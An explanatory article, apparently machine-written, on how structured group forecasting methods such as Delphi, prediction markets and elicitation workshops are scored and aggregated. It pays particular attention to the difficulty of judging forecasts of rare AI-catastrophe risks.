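# Which structured group foresight methods improve judgments of AI risk

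## The methods compared and how a forecast is scored

Structured group foresight methods combine several people's views about the future into one judgment. The best known are Delphi surveys, prediction markets, structured elicitation workshops and scenario planning. Companies use them to forecast sales, and engineers use them to estimate how often a rarely tested part will fail. In recent years researchers have also applied them to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), where data are scarce and decision-makers may have little to rely on except what informed people expect. Testing whether the methods make those expectations more accurate requires knowing what each method produces and how to score it against what happens.

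### Seven ways to get one answer from a group

The usual method is an unstructured meeting, in which members talk until they agree. The result is sometimes a number but more often a recommendation. *Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) lists common problems with such meetings: the person who talks most sways the group, whether or not that person knows most; much of the discussion is irrelevant; and the pressure to agree favours compromise.

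Andrew Van de Ven and André Delbecq developed the nominal group technique around 1971 to keep the discussion but reduce some of the pressure. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) describes a process in which members write down estimates alone, discuss them, and then estimate alone again. The result is the average or median (the middle value) of the final estimates. Groups also use the technique to set priorities. *Nominal Group Technique* (Dunham, 1998) describes a version in which members vote privately on a list of ideas to produce a ranking.

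Delphi replaces conversation with a survey in several rounds, in which anonymous panellists see a summary of the others' answers and may revise their own. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed it at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute with close ties to the US military. In an early exercise, recounted in heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an attack on the United States would need. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) wrote in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* that the method aimed for the most reliable consensus a group of experts could offer. By 1967 Dalkey put less weight on consensus, saying that a panel normally ends with a median and a spread of answers, and that the organisers make no particular effort to close the spread.

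In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. Americans bet on presidential elections in such markets in the late 1800s. *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups* (Green, Armstrong and Graefe, 2007) gives the example of a contract that pays $1 if Britain withdraws more than half its troops from Iraq by the end of 2007. If the last trade was at 22 cents, the market's probability is 0.22. Graefe and Armstrong cite a CNNMoney writer who misread a price in 2008, taking $80 on a US bail-out to mean that 80% of the participants expected one.

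In a prediction poll, forecasters state probabilities instead of trading, and update them as news arrives. The organisers score the forecasts and combine them with a formula. The format became prominent through forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency funded in the 2010s. Those tournaments also produced the superforecasters, generalists whom the organisers selected because their forecasts were among the most accurate.

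Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from experts and combining them. It developed in engineering, especially nuclear safety, where analysts needed failure rates for equipment that had hardly ever failed. In a typical workshop, each expert gives a best estimate and a range that should contain the truth with a stated probability, such as 90%. In one widely used version, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts give private estimates before and after a discussion.

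Scenario planning differs from the other methods because it produces a set of stories, usually with no probabilities attached. A group writes several detailed accounts of how the future might go and uses them to test its plans and assumptions. Herman Kahn wrote scenarios of nuclear war at RAND in the 1950s, and planners at the oil company Shell made the method famous in the 1970s.

These products differ in how well they can be checked. A probability can be scored once the outcome is known. A set of 90% ranges can be checked in a similar way, since about nine in ten should contain the true value. A ranking of priorities seldom has a true order to compare it with. A story states no odds and so cannot be scored, which means the case for scenario planning has to rest on other evidence, such as whether participants planned better afterwards. Green and colleagues count it as an advantage that Delphi,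 unlike a market, does not need an outcome to determine payouts. This lets Delphi cover more questions, but it also means that a panel can produce medians for decades without anyone being able to check their accuracy.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. If forecasts are well calibrated, about 20% of the events given a 20% probability happen. Calibration applies only to a set of forecasts, so a single forecast of 20% is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated, whatever the outcome.

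A classic table of 85 rain forecasts in Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, illustrates both calibration and discrimination. The forecasts were poorly calibrated, because rain fell only about half the time when the stated chance was between 80% and 100%. But rain fell 7% of the time when the stated chance was below 20%, so the forecaster could discriminate between wet and dry periods. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

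A forecaster can have perfect calibration and no discrimination. In Brier's other example, it rains on three of ten occasions. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every time is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone choose a dry day to pour concrete. The same is true of an AI forecaster who gives every proposed incident the historical average probability.

### Two scores

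The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination into one number. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Brier's original formula adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, and some authors still use that scale. The version used here has a single gap and runs from 0 to 1. On the original scale, the constant 30% forecast scores 0.42 and the real forecasts for the same ten occasions score 0.19. The improvement comes from discrimination, because the constant forecast was already perfectly calibrated.

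The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is zero, and worse forecasts get more negative scores. If a forecaster gives an event a 90% probability and it happens, the Brier score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the log score is ln 0.9 = −0.11. If the event does not happen, the Brier score is 0.9² = 0.81 and the log score is ln 0.1 = −2.30.

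| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, event happens | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | minus infinity |

Both scores are proper, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Raising a number to sound alarmed, or lowering it to sound sober, worsens their score on average.

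The Brier and log scores differ at the extremes, as the bottom row shows. A forecaster who calls something certain and is wrong takes the maximum Brier penalty but can recover over later questions, whereas under the log score they cannot recover. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends the log score for questions about human extinction for this reason. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) points out that if the true chance of an event is below one half, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true chance. With a true risk of 0.1%, a forecast of zero therefore scores better in expectation than one of 0.3%, although few people responsible for preventing a disaster would rank them that way.

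### Why rare events defeat scoring

Suppose the true probability of an event is p and a forecaster states q. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Even a perfect forecaster incurs the term p(1 − p), because the event is uncertain. The other term, (q − p)², is the penalty for error. Confusing 0.1% with 1% adds a penalty of 0.009² = 0.000081 per question. Saying 60% when the truth is 50% adds 0.01, more than a hundred times as much. Yet a tenfold error in the probability of a catastrophe could change a government's whole policy, whereas saying 60% instead of 50% would often have no effect.

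A small penalty is hard to detect, even over many questions, because the scores vary so much. If one forecaster always says 0.1% and another always says 1%, the first scores better by 0.000099 each time the event doesn't happen. When the event does happen, the second scores better by 0.0179, which offsets about 180 of those small gains. Which forecaster comes out ahead therefore depends on the few times the event happens.

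Serafini and colleagues give the mean and variance of such score differences, which determine how many questions are needed. For the average gap to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, the number of independent questions has to be about 16p(1 − p)/(0.009)², or roughly 200 if the truth is 0.1% and 2,000 if it is 1%. The figure of 200 is too optimistic, because the most likely number of events in 200 questions with a true risk of 0.1% is zero, and there would also be zero events 13% of the time if the risk were 1%. The log score still requires many questions, about 470 if the truth is 0.1% and 1,070 if it is 1%, by the same calculation.

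Forecasts that are closer together are even harder to tell apart. Serafini and colleagues compared a forecast of 0.1% with one a third as large, over 10,000 cases. When 0.1% was the true probability, the Brier score could not distinguish the two forecasts 79% of the time, and the log score could not 70% of the time. They chose 0.1% because it is close to the probability a model gave for a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck in 2009. That one earthquake cannot show whether the model was wrong, but seismologists at least have thousands of map squares to forecast.

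AI risk has far fewer than 10,000 cases, and they are not independent. One breakthrough or new law could change the answers to dozens of questions at once.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows why forecasters can't be judged only on the disasters that did happen. When only extreme outcomes count, even the most skilful forecasters look bad, and the way to look good is to always overstate extremes. Some people would use a scoring rule that deliberately penalises underestimates of an extinction risk more heavily than overestimates. Karger and colleagues reject the idea. They would collect unbiased probabilities first and let policymakers decide afterwards how much more they fear one error than the other. That seems right, because a probability inflated for safety's sake is no longer evidence about the risk.

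Asking for a full range of outcomes, such as a distribution over the number of deaths, does not solve the problem either. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) reviews proofs that proper scores cannot reliably distinguish between forecasts that differ only at the far extremes.

### Three kinds of AI risk question

Ordinary scoring works for near-term measurable questions, such as what a benchmark score or the number of reported incidents will be by a given date, if there are enough of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022, using the 38 questions that could be scored by mid-2025. That is enough questions to detect large differences in skill, but not small ones. However, a person can be excellent at predicting benchmark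 scores and have no particular insight into whether the systems being tested are dangerous.

Conditional questions are meant to link a capability to a later harm by asking how likely the harm is if the capability arrives and how likely it is if the capability does not. Karger and colleagues sketch a tree of such questions with invented numbers. In it, the chance of explosive economic growth by 2045 is 45% if AI passes a programming test by 2030 and 10% if it does not. Further along the branches, the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 ranges from 1% to 20%, depending on the path. A tree like this shows which early events should change people's minds, and therefore what to watch. But how much a capability raises a danger is the difference between two probabilities, and only one of the two conditions will occur, so the forecast for the other can never be scored.

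Forecasts of catastrophe itself, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI systems, are hard to score. There is no base rate, meaning no record of how often such events have happened, and the question resolves at most once, perhaps with no one left to score it. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* (2024), citing a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, notes that nobody knows whether short-range forecasting skill carries over to long horizons. It is therefore uncertain whether the natural fallback, trusting people who have done well on short-range questions, would work.

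Some checks on a forecast don't require knowing the outcome. Estimates should at least be coherent. A person who puts the chance of a war in the next three years below the chance of a war next year has made a mistake, whatever happens. Karger and colleagues also propose reciprocal scoring, in which two teams of strong forecasters each try to predict the other's median answer. This gives feedback in days instead of decades. But they acknowledge that two teams can agree because they share a misconception, and they would still score just as well.

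### Better than what?

A claim that a method improves judgment is incomplete without a stated alternative. A single expert is the easiest alternative to beat, because the median of any set of estimates is at least as close to the truth as half of the estimates in it, as Dalkey pointed out in 1967. The simple average of the participants' own estimates from before the procedure is harder to beat. If a workshop doesn't improve on that average, collecting the estimates by email would have been at least as accurate and taken less time. A manager choosing how to run a session may care more about how the method compares with an ordinary meeting.

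Whether a method appears to improve forecasts can depend on what it is compared with. In Graefe and Armstrong's laboratory comparison, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets all beat the participants' own earlier estimates, but only Delphi beat the simple average of those estimates by a statistically significant margin. None of the three had a significant overall advantage over ordinary meetings.

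The last baseline extends the recent trend and needs no group. Karger and colleagues warn that people have repeatedly struggled to beat even simple extrapolation. Extending the trend in a benchmark score takes almost no effort, so a panel that only matches it has added little. AI catastrophe has no trend to extend and no outcome against which to score a lone expert, an average or a meeting. A study of such forecasts can therefore show that a method made people agree more, or contradict themselves less, without showing that it made them more accurate.

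## Why pooling judgments reduces error and how talking can undo it

### The diversity identity

The average of several private estimates is hard to beat, for a reason that takes only a little algebra to show. Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 25, and they answer 10, 20 and 60. Their squared errors are 225, 25 and 1,225, or 491.67 on average. The mean of their answers is 30, which has a squared error of only 25. The difference, 466.67, is exactly the spread of the answers, meaning their average squared distance from their own mean. The same holds for any set of estimates:

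squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

25 = 491.67 − 466.67

Each person's error is the difference between their answer and the group mean, plus the difference between the group mean and the truth. Squaring this sum and averaging over the group cancels the cross terms, because differences from a mean add up to zero.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) traces the identity to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby on groups of neural networks. Many people know it as the diversity prediction theorem, the social scientist Scott Page's name for it. It also applies to probabilities if the outcome is counted as 1 or 0. If three forecasters say 10%, 30% and 80% and the event happens, their Brier scores average 0.447 and the spread is 0.087. The mean forecast, 40%, scores 0.36, the difference between the two.

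So the average is never worse than its members are on average, but the best member may do just as well or better. In the first example, the person who said 20 was as close as the mean. That is why some elicitation workshops give more weight to experts who do well on test questions.

The identity doesn't imply that more diverse groups make smaller errors, and *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises Page for arguing that they do. If the person who said 60 says 90 instead, the spread rises from 467 to 1,267, but the mean moves to 40 and its squared error rises from 25 to 225. Adding a badly informed person to a panel can also increase the spread. Diversity helps when people differ because they know different things, so that their errors point in different directions.

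### Correlated errors

Suppose that each forecaster's error averages zero and has variance s², and that any two forecasters' errors have correlation r. The average of n estimates then has variance

s²[1/n + r(n − 1)/n].

As the group grows, the 1/n term shrinks and the other term rises towards r. For twenty forecasters with r = 0.3, the bracket is 0.05 + 0.285 = 0.335, about the same as the 0.333 for three independent forecasters.

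Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that n forecasters whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r are equivalent to n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent forecasters. With r = 0.3, a hundred forecasters are equivalent to 3.26 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above 3.33. Five forecasters with r = 0.1 are equivalent to 3.57. An organiser should therefore prefer five people with different sources of information to a hundred who have all read the same things.

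Experts' judgments tend to be correlated. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, describe thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its advertising pages. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60, and other studies found 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Forecasts can also agree because they track the same truth, so their correlation is an imperfect guide to the correlation between their errors. If the errors at *Time* were correlated at 0.60, the thirteen people would have been worth about 1.6 independent forecasters.

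The correlation between experts' forecasts affects whom a panel should add. Broomell and Budescu give Robin Hogarth's formula for the correlation between a panel's average forecast and the truth. If ten experts' forecasts each correlate at 0.5 with the truth and at 0.5 with each other, their average correlates at 0.67 with the truth. Reducing the correlation between experts to 0.3 raises this to 0.82, slightly more than improving every expert's own correlation with the truth from 0.5 to 0.6 would.

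The same pattern appears when language models make the forecasts. Aitchison and colleagues tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models, on 113 questions from a 2025 forecasting tournament. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but removing it from the best team reduced accuracy the most, because its forecasts were less like the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost interchangeable. The researchers used the same questions to choose the best team and to score it, so the exact gains are uncertain.

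No method of pooling removes an error that everyone shares. If each answer in the opening example were 15 higher (25, 35 and 75), the spread would still be 466.67, but the squared error of the mean would rise from 25 to 400, and no one could detect the increase from the answers alone. Similarly, if every member of an AI panel relies on the same extrapolation of computing power, the pooled judgment will include that extrapolation's error, however many members the panel has. Close agreement is not reassuring either. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined expert panels on questions with known answers and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well a panel performed.

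### Mean, median or odds

The method used to combine probabilities matters a great deal for rare events. Suppose three experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The mean is 7.0% and the median is 1%. Another common method, the geometric mean of the odds, converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the three odds together, takes the cube root and converts the result back to a probability. The odds here are about 0.001, 0.0101 and 0.25, which gives about 1.3%.

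The rules react very differently when one expert changes their mind:

| Three forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 1.3% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 0.14% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 60% | 20.4% | 1% | 2.4% |

The mean depends almost entirely on the most worried expert's estimate. With the geometric mean of odds, one very confident sceptic can cut the result tenfold, and the result would be zero if that sceptic said zero. The median does not depend on how extreme either expert's estimate is.

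The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends taking the mean of experts' probabilities. If one expert has taken everything into account and the others add nothing, but nobody knows which expert it is, the mean is exactly right. It also keeps probabilities consistent, which the geometric mean of odds may not. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, so the total is only about 97%. The essay also argues that expected losses depend on probabilities, not their logarithms. If one expert says 3% and another says one in a billion, the possibility that the first has good reasons matters more to a decision than exactly how small the second estimate is.

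A commenter answered with the example of a lottery in which nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The mean is 1%, which would make the ticket a very good investment. Another commenter gave an example with the same numbers in which the tenth person is right. Ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine calculate the odds of a random match, while the tenth looks the sequence up and finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus.

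I̶n̶formation of this kind is missing from the forecasts themselves.

In *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier theory as favouring the mean when experts have much the same information, and averaging on a logarithmic scale when their sources are independent. They also show how asking one extra question can reveal what information the experts share.

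Suppose two experts estimate a quantity that is the sum of three numbers, each of which is zero on average. Both experts see the first number, which is 4. Only the first expert sees the second number, which is 3, and only the second expert sees the third, which is −1. They report 7 and 3, but the true total is 6. Averaging the reports gives 5, and adding them gives 10. If the organiser asks the first expert to predict the second expert's report, the first expert answers 4, because they know about the 4 and the number they cannot see is zero on average. The organiser can then subtract this shared 4 from each report, which leaves 3 and −1, and add the three numbers to get 6.

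Few AI risk panels ask such questions, and real experts cannot divide their knowledge so neatly. A panel that does not know what knowledge its experts share is partly guessing when it chooses a pooling rule. Because that choice can change the headline figure from 1% to 7%, the panel should publish the individual forecasts along with the pooled one.

### Extremising

Extremising means pushing a pooled probability away from 50%, usually by raising its odds to a power greater than one. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* justifies this partly by the limits of the probability scale. Someone whose best judgment is 98% can err upwards by only two points but downwards by far more, so random error pulls the mean, but not the median, towards 50%.

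The other reason is that each forecaster holds only part of the evidence. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it, and it lands heads. The chance that it is the two-headed coin is now 2/3. If two forecasters both saw that flip, both say 2/3, and the right pooled answer is also 2/3. If each saw a different flip of the same coin, and both flips landed heads, both still say 2/3, but the right pooled answer is 4/5, because two heads are stronger evidence than one. Squaring the odds, from 2:1 to 4:1, gives 4/5, but this is correct only if the flips were separate. The forecasts alone can't show whether they were, because they are the same in both cases.

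How much to extremise should therefore depend on how much information the forecasters have in common. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that forecasts from a close-knit team need little extremising, while forecasts from widely different sources need a lot. Workshop participants who have just spent a day sharing evidence are much more like the close-knit team.

Pushing the average away from 50% also assumes that people started at 50%. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) instead push it away from the prior, the estimate people would make before seeing their own evidence. They show that this can guarantee better results than averaging if each additional expert's information adds less than the last. But no fixed amount of pushing works well both when experts all have the same information and when they have none in common.

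The starting point matters a lot for rare events. Suppose two experts began at 1% and independent evidence moved each of them to 7%. Their combined evidence justifies a forecast of about 36%, but extremising the 7% by squaring its odds lowers it to 0.6%. AI catastrophe has no base rate to serve as an agreed starting point, so extremising a panel's forecast of it is hard to justify.

### What discussion does to the identity

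Discussion usually makes people's answers more alike. Whether that helps depends on why they moved, as four versions of the opening example show:

| What happens | Answers | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 10, 20, 60 | 491.67 | 466.67 | 25 |
| Everyone moves to the mean | 30, 30, 30 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Two people defer to the third | 40, 45, 60 | 616.67 | 72.22 | 544.44 |
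| The third corrects a misreading | 10, 20, 40 | 158.33 | 155.56 | 2.78 |

When everyone moves to the mean, the members become far more accurate individually, but the group's answer doesn't improve. A study that reports only individual improvement could therefore make a useless discussion look like a success. The spread of estimates also narrows whether two people defer to a bad estimate or one person corrects a mistake, so an organiser can't tell from growing agreement which has happened.

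### Cascades and deference to status

Herding can happen even when nobody is foolish or timid. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published models in which rational people ignore their own evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with people who choose in turn whether to adopt something. Each has a private clue that is more likely right than wrong, and sees the earlier choices but not the clues behind them.

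Ann's clue is favourable, so she adopts. Bob can infer her clue from her choice. If his clue is also favourable, he adopts too, and if it is unfavourable, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin. Carol sees that both adopted. Ann's clue was favourable and Bob's probably was, so Carol should adopt even if her own clue is unfavourable. This starts an information cascade, in which the next person can't infer Carol's clue from her choice and everyone after her is in the same position.

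If each clue is right with probability p, the cascade settles on the correct choice with probability p(p + 1)/[2(1 − p + p²)]. For p = 0.7 that is 75%, however many people join. If eleven people instead voted by secret ballot, each following their own clue, the majority would be right 92% of the time.

Status makes this worse. If Ann's clue is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time, Bob and everyone else should copy her. The group is then right 71% of the time instead of 75%, because it uses only one person's evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and that some courts still do. This order helps, but cascades can still form among the junior members.

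Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no should also help, since even a small change in someone's answer reveals something about their evidence. This helps less if people can only choose from a short list of round numbers. Incentives matter too. In Banerjee's model, people earn a reward only for guessing a number exactly, so copying someone who might be right is better than being slightly off, and the group can settle on a wrong number. The Brier score gives credit for coming close, which removes that reason to copy.

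A cascade is also fragile, because it rests on so little evidence that one new public fact can break it. The danger in this model comes from people seeing each other's choices without the clues behind them. If they can see the clues too, the group eventually gets the right answer.

### Hidden profiles

People in a meeting may not share the evidence that matters. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, imagine three people choosing between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, all equally convincing. Everyone knows all four facts for B and the same one fact for A. Each person also knows a different two of the remaining six facts for A. Each therefore sees four facts for B and three for A, and prefers B, even though together they have the evidence to see that A is better. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

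Discussion could fix the problem, but a fact that three people know has three chances of coming up. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three comes up 66% of the time and a private fact 30% of the time. On average the group hears 2.6 facts for B and 2.5 for A, so the discussion slightly favours B, the worse option. Stasser and Titus add that people tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, which tilts the discussion further towards B.

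*Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies in which groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. An AI risk panel has the same problem if its security specialist, chip engineer and economist each know something important that the others don't, but spend the afternoon discussing papers all three have read.

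### Polarisation

Discussion also tends to move a group further in the direction its members already leaned, a pattern Sunstein calls a striking empirical regularity in *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999). Members of a group that leans one way hear more arguments for that side, and they may also want to appear at least as committed to the group's view as everyone else.

A group is sometimes right to become more extreme after talking. The two coin-watchers should move from 2/3 to 4/5 once they learn that they saw separate flips. If they saw the same flip, moving to 4/5 counts one piece of evidence twice. In the same way, a panel worried about AI has good reason to become more worried if its members bring independent evidence, but not if they repeat one argument in different words or agree in order to fit in.

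Discussion does not always polarise groups. Sunstein (2000) observes that groups organised by the political scientist James Fishkin did not systematically polarise, and attributes this to the setting, in which organisers gave participants materials on each issue. With balanced materials, the arguments people hear depend less on who is in the room.

### What talking can add

Averaging judgments cannot pass on a fact that one person knows and the others need. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that three-person groups spent more of their discussion on information every member already had than on information only one member had, but that only the amount of the second kind they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

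Talking can also reveal that someone misread the question. Suppose the expert who gave a 20% chance of catastrophe thought the question included any serious accident, and would give 2% for human extinction. Correcting that estimate lowers the panel's mean from 7.0% to 1.0%. No aggregation rule could have detected the misreading.

Finally, discussion can expose weak reasons. Two forecasts that look independent may rest on the same blog post, or a forecaster may be confident because they misunderstood a benchmark. Exposing these problems improves the forecasts. It also helps the organiser judge how much information the panel shares, which affects which aggregation rule to choose and how much to extremise the result, if at all.

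### What a good procedure should do

The theory suggests that the organiser should choose people with different sources of information and collect their estimates and reasons privately before anyone speaks. The organiser should then circulate the reasons without names, ask each person what they know that others may not, and check that everyone is answering the same question. Participants should give their final estimates privately, so that nobody has to defend an earlier position or agree with a senior colleague. The organiser should decide in advance how to combine the estimates, because someone who decides afterwards can choose the method that gives the answer they prefer.

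The IDEA protocol follows much of this design. Delphi hides names to limit the influence of status, but if a panel circulates only medians, its members can't tell whether the others relied on the same evidence as they did. If the theory is right, Delphi panels should be more accurate when the summary includes reasons as well as numbers.

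## Laboratory comparisons of meetings, Delphi and prediction markets

Delphi's developers at RAND were testing it against ordinary discussion by 1968, and other researchers have since compared it with simple averages, meetings and nominal groups. Researchers added prediction markets to these comparisons late, and in 2007 Green and colleagues still found no evidence on whether Delphi or a market was more accurate. Most of the experiments asked students questions with known answers. Known answers make accuracy easy to measure, but it is unclear how far the results apply to experts judging AI risk.

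### How a Delphi runs

The organiser writes the questions and chooses a panel. Green and colleagues think 5 to 20 experts are enough, others recommend up to 60, and real panels range from fewer than ten people to more than a hundred. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) collected these figures in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* and found little theory or evidence behind the advice. A larger panel does not help if the organiser should be consulting research instead of asking a panel. Green and colleagues describe a Delphi on economic growth in which most panellists thought support for higher education helped and a few thought it did harm. They say the organisers should have looked up the research.

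In the first round, panellists often give a reason or a confidence rating with each answer. The organiser then sends the panel a summary and asks for revised answers. In principle the rounds continue until the answers stop changing much, so a panel can finish while still split into two camps. Many experiments stop after two rounds.

The organiser then takes the median or mean of the final answers, usually giving everyone equal weight. A newer version, real-time Delphi, has no rounds. Panellists log in when they like, see the current summary and revise their answers.

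The content of the summary is probably the most important choice. Suppose seven panellists put the chance of some event at 2%, 3%, 4%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 40%. If the organiser reports only the median, 5%, nobody learns that two people are seriously worried. Adding the quartiles, 3% and 30%, shows that some estimates are far above the median, and the full list shows that exactly two people are far above the rest. But panellists can learn only from written reasons whether those two misread the question or know about a test result that the others haven't seen.

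Reasons take longer to read, and a large panel produces many of them. In *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, Belton, Wright and colleagues looked for signs that this overloads or bores panellists and found none in groups of up to 19. However, they measured the panellists' experience, which doesn't show whether reading the reasons made their judgments more accurate.

### The record against averages and meetings

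*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reported the early RAND experiments, which used mostly students from the University of California, Los Angeles. A typical question was how many telephones Africa had in 1965. Between rounds, participants saw the median and quartiles of the previous answers. Their answers moved closer together, and the group median improved more often than it got worse, but the improvement was small.

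In one experiment, two groups of five alternated between Delphi and face-to-face discussion. Delphi was more accurate on 13 questions and discussion on 7. If neither method were better, Delphi would do at least this well 13% of the time by chance. In another experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. The median improved on eight questions and worsened on four. The same people then discussed the questions in twos and threes, which added almost nothing. The median improved on nine questions and worsened on eight.

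Dalkey also describes a study by Campbell, whose graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13, and groups that worked however they liked were more accurate on two. Campbell then asked all the groups to discuss some of the indices face to face. Discussion made the Delphi groups' forecasts worse in seven of nine cases but improved the other groups' forecasts in six of nine. One possible explanation is that the Delphi groups had already got most of the benefit of hearing from each other.

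In the most cited review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) counted the studies in which Delphi did better or worse than the average judgment of people who had not interacted. They also counted those in which it did better or worse than ordinary discussion groups. Graefe and Armstrong later repeated the second count, leaving out two papers that did not measure accuracy on numerical estimates.

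| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averages | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Discussion groups | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Discussion groups, numerical estimates only | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If Delphi and simple averaging were equally good, Delphi would win at least 12 of 14 studies that found a winner less than 1% of the time. The evidence against meetings is much weaker. If the methods were equally good, there would be at least five wins in six studies 11% of the time, and at least three in four 31% of the time. Counting wins also doesn't measure how large the gains were, and it will overstate Delphi's advantage if researchers tended not to publish its failures.

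Frits Woudenberg's 1991 review was less favourable to Delphi. Graefe and Armstrong summarise it as finding a slight advantage over unstructured discussion. Woudenberg also argued that agreement in a Delphi can come from pressure to conform and can therefore hide disagreement.

Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods. Of the earlier experiments that Graefe and Armstrong cite, one found nominal groups more accurate than Delphi and two found no difference. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published with the 1999 review, adds that there are few validation studies and that many of them leave out the relevant conditions. This makes it hard to work out why Delphi outperformed other methods in some studies.

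### Who moves and who holds

The usual explanation for Delphi's gains is that panellists who know more keep their answers, while those who know less move towards those answers. Suppose the true value is 25 and five panellists answer 10, 12, 15, 24 and 26. The mean is 17.4, and the organiser reports the median, 15, to the panel. If the two lowest panellists then move up to 15 and the others keep their answers, the mean rises to 19. If the two best-informed panellists move down to 15 instead, the mean falls to 13.4.

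The median stays at 15 in both cases because nobody has crossed it. A good argument might persuade someone to cross it, but the median alone gives them no reason to. Dalkey's medians did improve with only numerical feedback, perhaps because some students rethought the question and changed their minds for their own reasons.

Some evidence supports the explanation. Dalkey found that how far people moved their estimates depended on their distance from both the group median and the true answer, which they did not know. Bolger and colleagues cite an earlier study of Australian rules football forecasts that supported the related idea that people who are less confident than the rest of the group are more likely to change their minds.

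A panellist's confidence is useful only if it reflects knowledge, and Bolger and Wright warn in *Improving the Delphi process* that it may signal status instead of expertise. Hiding names doesn't remove social influence. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes a laboratory version of Delphi in which members saw only a summary of each other's answers but still influenced each other substantially.

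Bolger and colleagues tested the exchange of reasons by simulating the rest of each participant's panel, using answers and reasons that 30 other people had written beforehand. This avoids the main difficulty of Delphi experiments, which is that they need many participants. Bolger and colleagues calculated that a researcher comparing panels of five with panels of nine would need 60 panels of each size, or 840 people, to have a good chance of detecting a moderate effect. Earlier studies of panel size had at most seven panels per size.

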